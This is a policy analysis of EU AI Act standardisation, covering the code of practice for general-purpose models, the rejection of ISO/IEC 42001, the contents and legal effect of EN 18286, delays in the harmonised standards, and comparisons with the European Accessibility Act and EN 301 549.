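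The AI Office has opened one channel for firms that build on general-purpose models to report a model's developer, and another for whistleblowers. The firm behind the ranking program can use the first if it cannot get the information it is owed under Article 53. Such complaints are likely to show early on how much weight the Commission gives its own finding that the code is adequate.

### Codes or standards for general-purpose models?

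Speed is the main argument for a code. The experts finished their code within a year of the AI Act's entry into force and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission cited its first AI Act standard nearly three and a half years after the first request, and that standard covers only one of the ten items.

General-purpose models also change within months, so a standard that took three years to write would describe models that their developers had already replaced. The JRC paper noted how quickly AI techniques move from the laboratory into products. In M/613, the Commission defined the state of the art as good practice already accepted in the field, and there may be little accepted practice yet for some of the gravest risks. The systemic risks that developers must address include loss of control over a model and its use in attacks with biological weapons. A committee that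 needed consensus on how to test for these could take years, or settle for requirements so general that they add little to Article 55. A code should be easier to revise, because it needs no vote by the national standards bodies and, since July 2026, no implementing act.

The first argument against codes is that they don't offer the legal certainty of a presumption of conformity. The wording of the 2025 code can also be unclear. On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code came out, the Commission's publications office released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of Commitment 8 alone. That commitment requires a developer to decide who in the company oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. The analysis aims to establish how developers should interpret the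 commitment and which parts to implement first, and it includes a checklist. Such guidance is useful, but developers that signed in 2025 had to do without it. A standard might have been no clearer, though its drafters would have had to put the text through a public enquiry before the national bodies voted.

Codes are also subject to weaker outside checks, because the formal objection procedure for harmonised standards does not apply to them. The AI Board gives an opinion on a code, and the Commission then judges whether the code is adequate and later enforces the law against the companies that rely on it. If the code's requirements for developers are too weak, the Commission has to correct its own earlier judgement.

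A weaker objection is that companies can refuse to sign, or can sign only one chapter, as xAI did. Harmonised standards are voluntary too, and in both cases a company that chooses another method has to defend it.

A harmonised standard and the code can cover different duties. The information a developer should record about a model, and the information it should give to firms that build on it, probably change more slowly than the methods for detecting dangerous capabilities. The code already has a form for this information. If developers use the form for a few years and the firms that depend on them find it sufficient, a standards committee could adopt much of its content, as the European standards organisations did with WCAG. For the duties on systemic risk, a code that experts can revise quickly is the better choice for now, provided the Commission is willing to say when it has become inadequate.

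## Why was ISO/IEC 42001 rejected, and what does EN 18286 cover instead?

The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for quality management, one of the ten items in its request, and JTC 21 wrote a new standard, EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems and was published in December 2023. It was an obvious text for CEN and CENELEC to adopt, much as EN 301 549 took over WCAG for websites.

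### A standard for any organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It sets requirements for how the organisation manages that work, including its policy, responsibilities, training, internal audits and reviews by top management. It covers the properties an individual AI system must have in much less detail. Its main clauses follow the template ISO uses for all its management standards, so a company can use it alongside ISO 9001 on quality or ISO/IEC 27001 on information security.

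ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The organisation sets its own objectives for AI, decides which risks to accept and chooses measures to deal with the rest. An annex lists 38 possible measures, called controls, on matters such as data quality. The organisation must record which controls it uses and why it leaves the others out.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. But the organisation itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

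Suppose the provider of the program that ranks job applicants finds that an update disadvantages about 200 older applicants a year. It estimates a 2% chance per year of losing a lawsuit that would cost €500,000, an expected loss of €10,000. Correcting the fault would cost €40,000. (All the figures are invented.) If the provider considers only its own finances, it will leave the fault alone. A conscientious user of ISO/IEC 42001 would also consider the 200 applicants and might well correct the fault, but the standard sets no threshold for doing so. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider has to start from the risk to the applicants' rights, so a low risk of being sued doesn't justify leaving the fault alone.

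### The Commission's objections

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the management system. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by adamleonsmith on the draft European standard, reports that the AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the ISO standard was not fully aligned with the final Act.

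The reply gives these two reasons in a single sentence, without going through the ISO standard clause by clause, but both are easy to follow from the Commission's other documents. In its 2025 request for standards, the Commission repeated the Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under that definition, a chance that the program sells badly is not a risk, and a chance that it sells well cannot offset harm to applicants. The objectives differ in a similar way, since a company uses ISO/IEC 42001 to manage AI responsibly while pursuing its own aims, whereas Article 17 requires a management system that ensures compliance with the Act.

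The freedom to choose controls would have been a further obstacle, although the Commission did not mention it in this part of its reply. According to adamleonsmith, a harmonised standard may not let a provider make arbitrary decisions, such as choosing which controls to apply from the list in ISO/IEC 42001. This is consistent with the Commission's checklist for assessing standards. If a provider could follow the standard while leaving out the controls on data, an authority could hardly presume that the provider managed its data properly.

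CEN and CENELEC may still use ISO standards that are compatible with the Act. The Commission has previously cited the European version of ISO 13485, a quality management standard for medical devices. ISO 13485 was written to help manufacturers satisfy regulators, so its aim already matched the law's. Its full title includes "requirements for regulatory purposes", and the title of EN 18286 has a similar phrase.

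The Commission's refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 seems justified. CEN and CENELEC could have adopted the standard with amendments, replacing its definition of risk and making some of the controls compulsory, and companies could then have kept to one system worldwide. But these amendments would have changed the standard's central concept and its purpose, leaving mostly ISO's general template. JTC 21 used much of that template anyway. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment, 16 of the 30 definitions relating to management systems come from ISO's common text, some with changes. The refusal does leave firms that sell worldwide with two overlapping standards to follow.

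### Why WCAG fared better

The European standards organisations adopted W3C's accessibility guidelines, even though EU law does not recognise W3C as a standards body, but they did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The publisher's formal status therefore did not decide which text they used.

The order of events probably mattered more. WCAG 2.0 was almost eight years old when Parliament and the Council adopted the Web Accessibility Directive, and they built Article 4 around its four principles, so a standard based on WCAG was almost certain to share the directive's aim. By contrast, the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already contained the quality management article, more than two and a half years before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001. Their standard had to fit a legal text that other people had written for a different purpose.

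WCAG and ISO/IEC 42001 also apply to different things. WCAG's success criteria apply to the web page that a disabled person uses, and the directive protects that same person. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation, which may be a provider, a customer or both, and affects the applicant only through the organisation's decisions. The JRC had already warned in 2024 that international AI standards tend to focus on the organisation.

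ISO/IEC 42001 has more in common with the requirements for ticket machines, the part of the accessibility case that went less smoothly. ISO and IEC assumed that an organisation sets its own objectives and risk limits, much as W3C had assumed that users bring their own assistive technology. In both cases, where the assumption did not hold, the European drafters kept what they could and wrote the rest themselves.

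### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth now

Because the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate against it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Companies may still have good reasons to keep the certificate, since its value to customers, insurers or buyers outside the EU does not depend on the Act.

The work behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is also useful under the Act. A certified provider will already have named the people responsible for its AI, trained its staff and set up internal audits, and it can reuse those arrangements. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 has one annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001 and another that matches them with those of ISO 9001. These tables help a company find gaps, but they have no legal effect.

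ISO/IEC 42001 leaves considerable gaps when compared with Article 17. Slides by BSI (2026), the British standards body, show that it has nothing equivalent to Article 17's requirements for a regulatory compliance strategy, serious incident reporting or communication with authorities. Its data management controls are optional, and for monitoring after sale it offers only an evaluation of the organisation's own performance. BSI says EN 18286 does not replace ISO/IEC 42001. BSI sells certification and so has an interest in companies using both, but its description is accurate. Article 17 binds providers, so it does not cover a company that uses AI systems made by others, and such a company may still find the ISO standard useful.

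A provider can also forgo EN 18286 and show directly that its existing ISO system meets Article 17, but filling the gaps and justifying the result would probably be more work than following the European standard.

### What EN 18286 contains

The national standards bodies' formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's newsletter item *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* accordingly dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption to 12 July, presumably because formal approval followed the vote. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

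The standard is mainly for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it applies in every sector, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Its most important feature is its definition of quality. ISO 9000, the vocabulary behind ISO 9001, defines quality as the degree to which a set of inherent characteristics fulfils requirements, which include what customers expect. In the draft, JTC 21 deleted "degree" and "inherent" and put "regulatory" before "requirements", so quality means compliance with the AI Act. The quality of a program that sorts job applicants, for example, depends only on whether it complies with the Act, not on how fast it is or how much employers like it.

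The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The table follows the October 2025 draft, and the last column matches the draft's headings to the points of Article 17(1). Some numbering changed in the final edition.

| Clause | Subjects | Related points of Article 17(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, quality management system | Which rules apply, the scope of the system, the compliance strategy, documents | (a) compliance strategy, (e) technical specifications, (k) record-keeping |
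| 5, management responsibility | Quality policy, roles and authority | (m) accountability |
| 6, planning | Risks to the working of the management system, measurable objectives | None directly |
| 7, support | Resources, competence, communication | (j) communication, (l) resources |
| 8, product realisation | Risks, stages of the life cycle, design, testing, data, environmental sustainability, product documentation | (b) design, (c) development, (d) testing, (f) data, (g) risk management |
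| 9, operation and control | Monitoring in use, suppliers, changes to the system, serious incidents, faults | (h) post-market monitoring, (i) serious incidents |
| 10, performance evaluation | Review, improvement, planned changes | None directly |

The draft deals with risk in two places. Clause 6.1 covers risks to how the management system functions, such as the resignation of the only employee who understands the logs. Clause 8.1 covers risks on the product side of the standard, including harm to people. This separation keeps part of ISO's approach without letting a company treat risks to itself as a substitute for risks to applicants.

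Some of the content, including that on environmental sustainability, goes beyond the requirements of Article 17(1). Clause 7.2, on competence, is hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist, under which standards should not regulate the competence of firms, although a quality management standard can hardly avoid doing so.

Unlike the web chapter of EN 301 549, the draft has no normative references, meaning other documents that a user must also follow. An annex explains how the draft relates to the other standards that JTC 21 is preparing, for example on risk management, but the annex contains no requirements.

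### One point of Article 17(1), from law to evidence

Point (i) of Article 17 requires procedures for reporting serious incidents under Article 73, and clause 9.5 of draft EN 18286 covers the same subject. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the draft as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit.

On 3 March, an employer writes to the provider of the ranking program. Since the last update, the program has ranked almost no applicants over 50 near the top. The draft defines a complaint as a statement claiming that a system breaks the rules or has caused harm, so the letter counts as a complaint even without proof. The provider compares the rankings before and after the update and concludes on 10 March that the update caused the pattern.

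Under the Act, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights is a serious incident, and age discrimination in recruitment could be such a breach. Article 73 requires the provider to tell the market surveillance authority as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Lawyers could argue about whether the provider became aware on 3 or 10 March, so a careful provider would report on 10 March, and in any case no later than 18 March.

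If the authority later asks how the provider handles incidents, the provider would want to have these records:

- the written procedure, with the name of the person who decides whether to report and of a deputy;
- the employer's letter and the date it arrived;
- the comparison of rankings, including the versions of the program and the data used;
- the report to the authority and proof of when it was sent;
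- the correction of the update, and a test showing that it worked;
- the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed why testing had missed the fault.

The first record shows that a procedure exists, and the others show that staff followed it. The records fall under different clauses, with roles in clause 5.3, faults and their correction in clause 9.6, and the managers' discussion in clause 10.2. A provider that has only an incident form would therefore not have applied the standard.

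Point (i) requires procedures, so a presumption based on EN 18286 would cover only those procedures. The authority would have to presume that the provider's procedure is good enough, but it could still find that the provider reported too late or that the program discriminated.

### What Annex ZA claims

Annex ZA, the correspondence table of EN 18286, covers Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), but not Article 17(2) to (4).

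The three omitted paragraphs mostly adjust the duty for particular providers. Paragraph 2 makes the effort proportionate to the provider's size. Paragraph 3 lets firms such as medical device makers, which already need a quality management system under another EU law, build the AI requirements into that system. Paragraph 4 allows banks and other financial institutions to rely largely on their existing internal governance rules. Writing a technical clause for any of these would be difficult.

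In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council allowed small and medium-sized enterprises with no partner or linked companies to comply with parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, an option once reserved for the very smallest firms. The Commission is to write guidelines on which parts. A start-up that uses this option must rely on those guidelines, because Annex ZA does not specify how much it may leave out. If it follows the whole standard instead, its size makes no difference.

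EN 18286 covers much less of Article 11 than the Commission wanted when it left technical documentation mainly to the quality management standard. The first sentence of Article 11(1) only requires a provider to draw up the documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The next subparagraph and Annex IV set out what the documentation must contain. A provider can therefore follow EN 18286 and have its documentation ready on time, but still have no presumption of conformity for its contents.

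The table does not include Articles 9, 10, 14 or 15 either. Under Article 17(1)(g), the provider's quality management system must include the risk management system that Article 9 requires. EN 18286 can help show that it is included, but a separate standard covers whether the risk management system satisfies Article 9. The CEN-CENELEC newsletter says that EN 18286 "also addresses" risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but this does not mean that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with those articles.

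CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which announced the standard's publication, calls it one of the first building blocks and says it will give companies a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, especially with Article 17. The announcement also says "This standard changes everything", which is an exaggeration.

### Does Article 40(1) reach Article 17?

There is some doubt whether EN 18286 can give a presumption of conformity even with Article 17, because for high-risk systems Article 40(1) mentions only Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), and Article 17 is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives the standard a presumption for one sentence of Article 11 and for none of Article 17, although nearly all of the standard is about Article 17.

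The grammar of Article 40(1) adds a second, less serious problem. The presumption applies to high-risk AI systems that conform to a standard, but a quality management system belongs to a company, and a ranking program cannot have trained staff or a reporting procedure. The legislators evidently did not mind such loose wording, because in the same sentence they wrote that general-purpose AI models conform with the "obligations" in Chapter V, which are duties of the companies that provide the models. But this also shows that they could extend the presumption to obligations when they wanted to, and they did so only for general-purpose models.

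The European Commission also read the article narrowly at first, and a recital to its 2025 request described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. A few recitals later, the Commission asked for harmonised standards that also specify the requirements of Article 17, but it did not explain what legal effect those standards would have. The draft standard contains a similar inconsistency. Its Annex ZA is about "essential requirements", which a note in the standard's definitions places in Section 2.

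The best argument for a presumption comes from the July 2026 amendments. The European Parliament and Council added text to Article 40(2) under which the standards for firms also subject to EU product laws are to facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with the requirements or obligations in Sections 2 and 3. The reference to Section 3 would make little sense if no standard could give a presumption for it. A recital to the amending regulation also mentions cited standards that give a presumption of conformity with the "requirements or obligations" of the Act.

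One can still read the new text more narrowly. It instructs the Commission to request certain documents but does not itself create a presumption. It also lists the AI Act's requirements alongside those of the product laws, so "presumption" may refer only to whatever each law already provides.

Parliament and the Council could have removed the doubt in the same regulation, where they made what they called a technical correction to Article 43(3). The correction added the missing reference to Article 17, so that the assessment of products with high-risk AI also includes the quality management system. They left the wording of Article 40(1) unchanged, which suggests that they either wanted the narrow presumption or overlooked the problem. An oversight is plausible, since the sentence seems not to have been proofread very carefully. The 2024 text, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised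 standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), refers to obligations "set out in of Chapter V".

Decision 2026/2274 cannot settle the question, because the Commission can decide to publish the reference of a standard, but only Parliament and the Council can change the legal effect of publication. Common specifications would not solve this either, since Article 41 is also limited to Section 2.

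Authorities will probably treat EN 18286 as giving a presumption of conformity with Article 17(1). The Commission requested the standard for that purpose, assessed it and cited it, and the amended Article 40(2) supports that reading. EU courts also consider a provision's purpose and context. But the literal wording supports the opposite reading, so the question remains open. The presumption for the first sentence of Article 11(1) is secure, because Article 11 is in Section 2.

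If a court took the literal view, a provider could still show that it had followed a text which the Commission found to satisfy Article 17(1). Its position would resemble that of a company that follows the code of practice for general-purpose models. The accessibility directive never had this problem, because its Article 6(1) attaches the presumption to Article 4, which contains the duty.

Most providers of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses check their own quality management, so the question would come up only if a market surveillance authority challenged them. It is likely to come up sooner for biometric systems that go to a notified body. According to adamleonsmith, the notified body examines the quality management documents, keeps the approved system under surveillance and assesses proposed changes. It has to decide whether following EN 18286 is enough or whether it must judge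 each procedure directly against Article 17. Parliament and the Council could settle the question by naming Article 17 in Article 40(1), preferably before the duties for these systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027.

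## What happens when the law is ready before the standard?

When the European Accessibility Act began to apply on 28 June 2025, the Commission had not yet cited any version of EN 301 549 for it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would also have started without a cited standard on 2 August 2026, but Parliament and the Council postponed them six days before that date.

### How long the standards took

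The table shows the time from a request or a finished W3C text to the adoption or citation of the standard. Two rows use the expected citation date of EN 301 549 V4.1.1, 16 December 2026.

| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| M/376 (December 2005) | Adoption of EN 301 549 V1.1.1 (January 2014) | 8 years 1 month |
| M/554 (April 2017) | Citation of V2.1.2 (December 2018) | 1 year 8 months |
| WCAG 2.1 (June 2018) | Citation of V2.1.2 (December 2018) | 6 months |
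| M/587 (September 2022) | Expected citation of V4.1.1 (December 2026) | 4 years 3 months |
| WCAG 2.2 (October 2023) | Expected citation of V4.1.1 (December 2026) | 3 years 2 months |
| M/593 (May 2023) | Citation of EN 18286 (October 2026) | 3 years 5 months |

WCAG 2.1 took six months to get through the European process because the European drafters worked in parallel with W3C. WCAG 2.2 will have taken about six times as long, although anyone could read and copy the finished text from October 2023. This is probably because the organisations combined the update with a larger revision. V4.1.1 is also the first version developed specifically with the European Accessibility Act in mind (National Disability Authority, 2026), so WCAG 2.2 had to wait for the rest of the revision.

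EN 18286 was not slow by these measures. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, 3 years and 2 months after M/593, and the Commission cited it less than three months later. That was faster than the four-year average the Commission aims for in its October 2026 proposal on standardisation. But EN 18286 is the first of ten requested items to be cited, so the others will take longer. The AI Act had allowed only two years between its entry into force and the main duties for high-risk systems.

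### The first year of the European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive, extends accessibility duties to private firms, including online shops, banks and e-book sellers. It applies to firms that trade in the EU, wherever they are based. The Commission requested standards for it in September 2022 through M/587, less than three years before the duties began.

By June 2025 the Commission had cited V3.2.1 of EN 301 549, but only for the Web Accessibility Directive. A presumption of conformity under one law does not carry over to another, so an online shop that met every relevant clause of V3.2.1 had no presumption that it complied with the European Accessibility Act. V3.2.1 also has no table matching its clauses to the Act's requirements. V4.1.1 adds one so that firms can use the standard for the Act once the Official Journal cites it for that purpose, as hidde.blog's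 *New EN 301 549 adopted* explains.

The shop could still build to V3.2.1 and argue that the Commission had already accepted the same criteria for public websites. An authority would probably find that persuasive, but the shop had to make the argument itself. In France, firms could also test their sites against the RGAA, the national accessibility framework.

Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, describes two French cases from this period. In July 2025, within weeks of the start date, two associations of disabled people complained about the websites of four large retailers, and in November they sued. In June 2026 a court gave Carrefour six months to make its website and app conform, with a daily penalty for any delay after that. Carrefour had pointed out that it met 71% of the RGAA, about twice its score three years earlier. The court answered, in essence, that the case concerned whether people could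 use the site, not how hard the company had worked on it.

The case against Auchan failed, although disabled testers had assessed 13 sections of its website and failed 9 of them. The court applied a threshold from a 2005 French law, which covers only companies with revenue of at least €250 million. The complainants have appealed, because the European Accessibility Act exempts only firms with fewer than ten staff and under €2 million in revenue.

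According to Wilson, neither result depended on the missing citation. A presumption of conformity would not have helped Carrefour, which did not claim to meet the national framework in full. The missing citation mainly matters for firms that fully meet V3.2.1 and are challenged anyway, and monitoring of public websites suggests that few such firms exist. The associations sued and the court ordered repairs even though no standard had been cited.

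### V4.1.1 and the citation expected in December

ETSI published V4.1.1 on 2 September 2026. Its clauses on web pages, documents and software now refer to WCAG 2.2, which has nine new success criteria, six of them at levels A and AA. One of the six requires buttons and other targets to measure at least 24 by 24 pixels or to have enough space around them, with some exceptions. An online shop with tiny, tightly packed buttons could satisfy WCAG 2.1 at level AA but would fail the new criterion.

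Other changes come from the European drafters. According to hidde.blog, they reworded the requirement on user preferences, which used to apply only to software, to cover web pages and documents too. They also made the requirement for authoring tools (programs for creating content) more specific.

The standard moved from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2 in September 2026, but its publication did not change what the law requires. Wilson mistakenly writes that the Act itself switched then. The National Disability Authority is more careful about the date, saying that V3.2.1 stays in force until V4.1.1 is cited. Even after that, a firm may choose another way to comply, so the Authority overstates the effect when it says V4.1.1 will become "legally binding".

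As of 5 December 2026, the Commission was expected to cite the new version of EN 301 549 on 16 December. If it does, firms will have spent nearly 18 months under the European Accessibility Act without a presumption of conformity based on the standard. Public bodies will also need to know how long they can keep using V3.2.1. In 2021 the Commission let the old and new versions overlap for six months.

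Inspectors need time as well. Luxembourg's government tests websites and apps with its own frameworks, RAWeb and RAAM, and plans new versions of both for early 2027, according to Service information et presse's *La version 2 du RAWeb et du RAAM débarque début 2027* (2026). By then, WCAG 2.2 will be more than three years old.

### The AI standards still missing

In April 2025, JTC 21 expected its drafts to go out for public consultation one after another that summer, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs the newsletter for a JTC 21 group that tries to widen participation. The first of them, the draft of EN 18286, went out in the autumn. The table shows where the other drafts stood at the end of the year, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

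| Subject | Draft | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Committee finishing its review of more than 400 requests for reconsideration |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry expected on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Public enquiry expected on 11 February 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft expected by early 2026; more contributors needed |
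| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Full redraft under way after comments from the Commission |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Editorial team restarted; public enquiry planned by February 2026 |

None of these had become a published standard by July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists EN 18286 as published and the drafts on risk management, datasets, bias, cybersecurity and conformity assessment as still under development. JTC 21 had also split logging, transparency and human oversight into three parts of prEN 18229. Part 2, previously the draft on accuracy and robustness, was now titled "Transparency", and the sheet lists no other general standard on accuracy and robustness. But it includes only 17 of the committee's 35 projects, so that work may continue under another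 number.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition of the cybersecurity draft dated 1 July 2026, which suggests that the public enquiry had begun or was about to. The Slovenian edition of the EN 18286 draft is dated 1 January 2026, nine and a half months before its citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard in mid-April 2027.

That would leave providers about seven and a half months before the duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027. *Making digital regulation work*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy website about a study that interviewed 23 European AI providers, estimates that a firm needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single technical standard, and counts about 35 standards relevant to the Act. A firm that needs 12 months would have needed the standard by 2 December 2026, while one that needs six would need it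 by early June 2027. A firm may also have to implement several standards at once.

### Why they are late

ETUC reported that Commission officials at JTC 21's November 2025 meeting attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The call for more contributors on datasets supports this explanation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions grants to CEN and CENELEC that can pay for outside experts where the committee lacks them.

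The quality of the drafts was another problem. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, and the European Commission told the Ombudsman that the main faults were in the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. The cybersecurity draft needed a rewrite because the Commission did not think it could support a presumption of conformity. The Commission has since decided to assess each requested standard before the public enquiry, which should prevent a late refusal but adds an early step.

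JTC 21 is also very large, with about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November meeting. CEN and CENELEC describe the participation as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. Because the committee works by consensus, it has to deal with all the comments so many people make.

The Commission is partly responsible, because it made its first request before legislators had settled the text of the Act. The drafters also had no equivalent of WCAG to copy. Their shortage of experts would have mattered less if they had been adapting a finished text.

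### Skipping the formal vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on a faster procedure to make the AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the procedure exceptional and temporary.

A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finishes the six most delayed drafts and sends them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft then goes to public enquiry as usual. If the enquiry result is positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and publish the standard, leaving the enquiry comments for the next version.

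The second part is a loss for those who comment. A consumer group might find during the enquiry that a clause on bias ignores age. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway and skip the vote, the clause goes into the first edition unchanged. If the Commission then cites that edition, providers can rely on the clause until a new version replaces it, which the accessibility case shows may take years. JTC 21 has promised to start on the next version immediately after publication, but that promise doesn't include a completion date. The Commission can still refuse or restrict the citation if the fault is serious enough.

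EN 18286 does not seem to have skipped the formal vote. Its public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and iTeh Standards records a formal vote in June. Some numbering also differs between the enquiry draft and the final edition, so JTC 21 evidently revised the text in between. Skipping the vote might have saved a few months and made the standard ready for citation before the original deadline of 2 August.

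### How the delay changed the AI Act

In its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Once the Commission had confirmed that the support was in place, providers of Annex III systems would have had six months to comply, and makers of products with high-risk AI 12 months. The proposal also set final dates, after which the rules would apply even without that confirmation.

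Parliament and the Council kept the final dates but dropped the link between the start date and the availability of standards. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They say in the preamble that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities would have raised costs too much to justify the original date. They add that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time.

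A fixed date has clear advantages. Under the Commission's proposal, a provider could not have known in early 2026 whether its duties would begin in a few months or at the end of 2027. The pace of a private committee would also have determined when a law on fundamental rights took effect, and some companies on that committee would have gained from a delay. But the law will now apply in December 2027 even if half the standards are missing.

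The change came very late. The legislators adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. Until July, a cautious provider had to prepare for 2 August without a cited standard, and it may have wasted some of the money it spent on temporary solutions.

### Why the Commission did not write the rules itself

The missed deadline in M/613 gave the European Commission a ground for adopting common specifications. But in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any "at this stage". It was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider common specifications if the standards CEN and CENELEC delivered were inadequate.

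Guidance is quicker to write than a standard, but like the code of practice for general-purpose models, it gives no presumption of conformity. A provider of a biometric system would still need the outside assessment under Article 43, even if it followed the guidance.

Some of the guidance will also arrive late. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on plans for monitoring AI systems after sale, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. Its guidelines for makers of products covered by other EU safety laws are due by 1 August 2027, a year before those makers' duties begin.

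The Commission's reluctance to write common specifications is understandable, since its officials would have needed the same scarce experts as the committee, and a rival text might have discouraged the committee. But it could have written specifications only for the subjects where drafting was furthest behind. The fallback in the Web Accessibility Directive filled a similar gap, although its legislators had a usable text to refer to.

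### Who bears the cost

When a law applies without a standard, most of the burden falls on firms, which have to work out what the law requires, defend their answer and perhaps redo the work when the standard appears. Small firms suffer more because legal and technical advice costs them more relative to their sales. But the people the law protects can use their rights from the first day, as Carrefour's customers did.

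It was reasonable to apply the European Accessibility Act before a harmonised standard had been cited in the Official Journal. Firms had no presumption of conformity, but they could work from EN 301 549 V3.2.1, WCAG 2.1 and years of practice on public websites. An online shop built to those standards in 2025 will have to meet a few more criteria for WCAG 2.2, but will seldom have to be rebuilt.

Providers of high-risk AI had far less to work from in August 2026. EN 18286 was available but not yet cited in the Official Journal, and JTC 21 had not finished the standards on risk management, data or cybersecurity. All biometric providers would have needed an outside assessor while member states were still setting up the conformity assessment system. Some might have been unable to sell a sound product lawfully because no assessor was ready to check it.

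Postponement shifts the burden to the people affected by the systems. If a program that ranks job applicants handles 30,000 applications a month (an invented figure), it will rank 480,000 over the extra 16 months before its provider has to meet the Act's requirements on bias, logs or human oversight. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but an applicant will find it harder to prove a case if the provider keeps no logs.

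The effect can also outlast the new dates. The European Parliament and Council confirmed that if a provider lawfully markets one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A ranking program that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore benefit, whereas the original cut-off was August 2026. Frequent software changes limit the advantage, but a provider now has a reason to launch early and put off major improvements.

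The delay benefits companies that use AI as well as those that sell it. Banks, for example, use AI to decide who gets a loan. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported in June that banks were glad of the extra time, although from August they would still have to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. Firms that had already prepared for 2026 gain less, since they paid for compliance early and now compete with rivals that waited.

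A partial postponement would have been fairer. The case for delay is strong where a provider needs a notified body or where no agreed test exists for a property such as robustness. It is weaker for duties that a competent firm can meet without a standard, such as keeping logs, documenting the system and giving a named person the power to override it. The legislators could have applied those duties in 2026 and postponed the rest. Separate dates would have complicated the law, and some of the duties depend on one another, but job applicants would have had some protection 16 months earlier.

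If the remaining standards are still missing on 2 December 2027, providers of AI systems will have to comply with the law before its standards are ready, as online shops had to in June 2025, but they will have less to rely on in the meantime. Providers that sell face recognition software will also have to pay for an outside assessor, unless the Commission has adopted common specifications by then. As of February 2026, it was not planning to do so.

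## Can the AI Act's requirements be written as tests?

Standards committees can turn parts of the AI Act into tests that give the same result whoever carries them out. For most of the requirements, though, somebody also has to decide which result is good enough. W3C had already made those decisions for the website requirements in EN 301 549. The draft AI standards mostly leave these decisions to the provider, which makes the drafts closer to medical device standards than to EN 301 549.

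### The Commission's checklist

Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and requirements must concern the product, not the firm. Standards must also be consistent with EU law, without interpreting its requirements or repeating them unsuitably. Outside consultants apply the checklist in other fields, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that for the AI standards it relies on its own staff in the AI Office and the JRC.

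WCAG's contrast criterion is easy to write as a test because it sets a measurable limit on a property of the page. The criterion on text alternatives is harder to test consistently because it depends on the tester's judgement. The Commission still cited EN 301 549, so it cannot have required perfectly reproducible tests.

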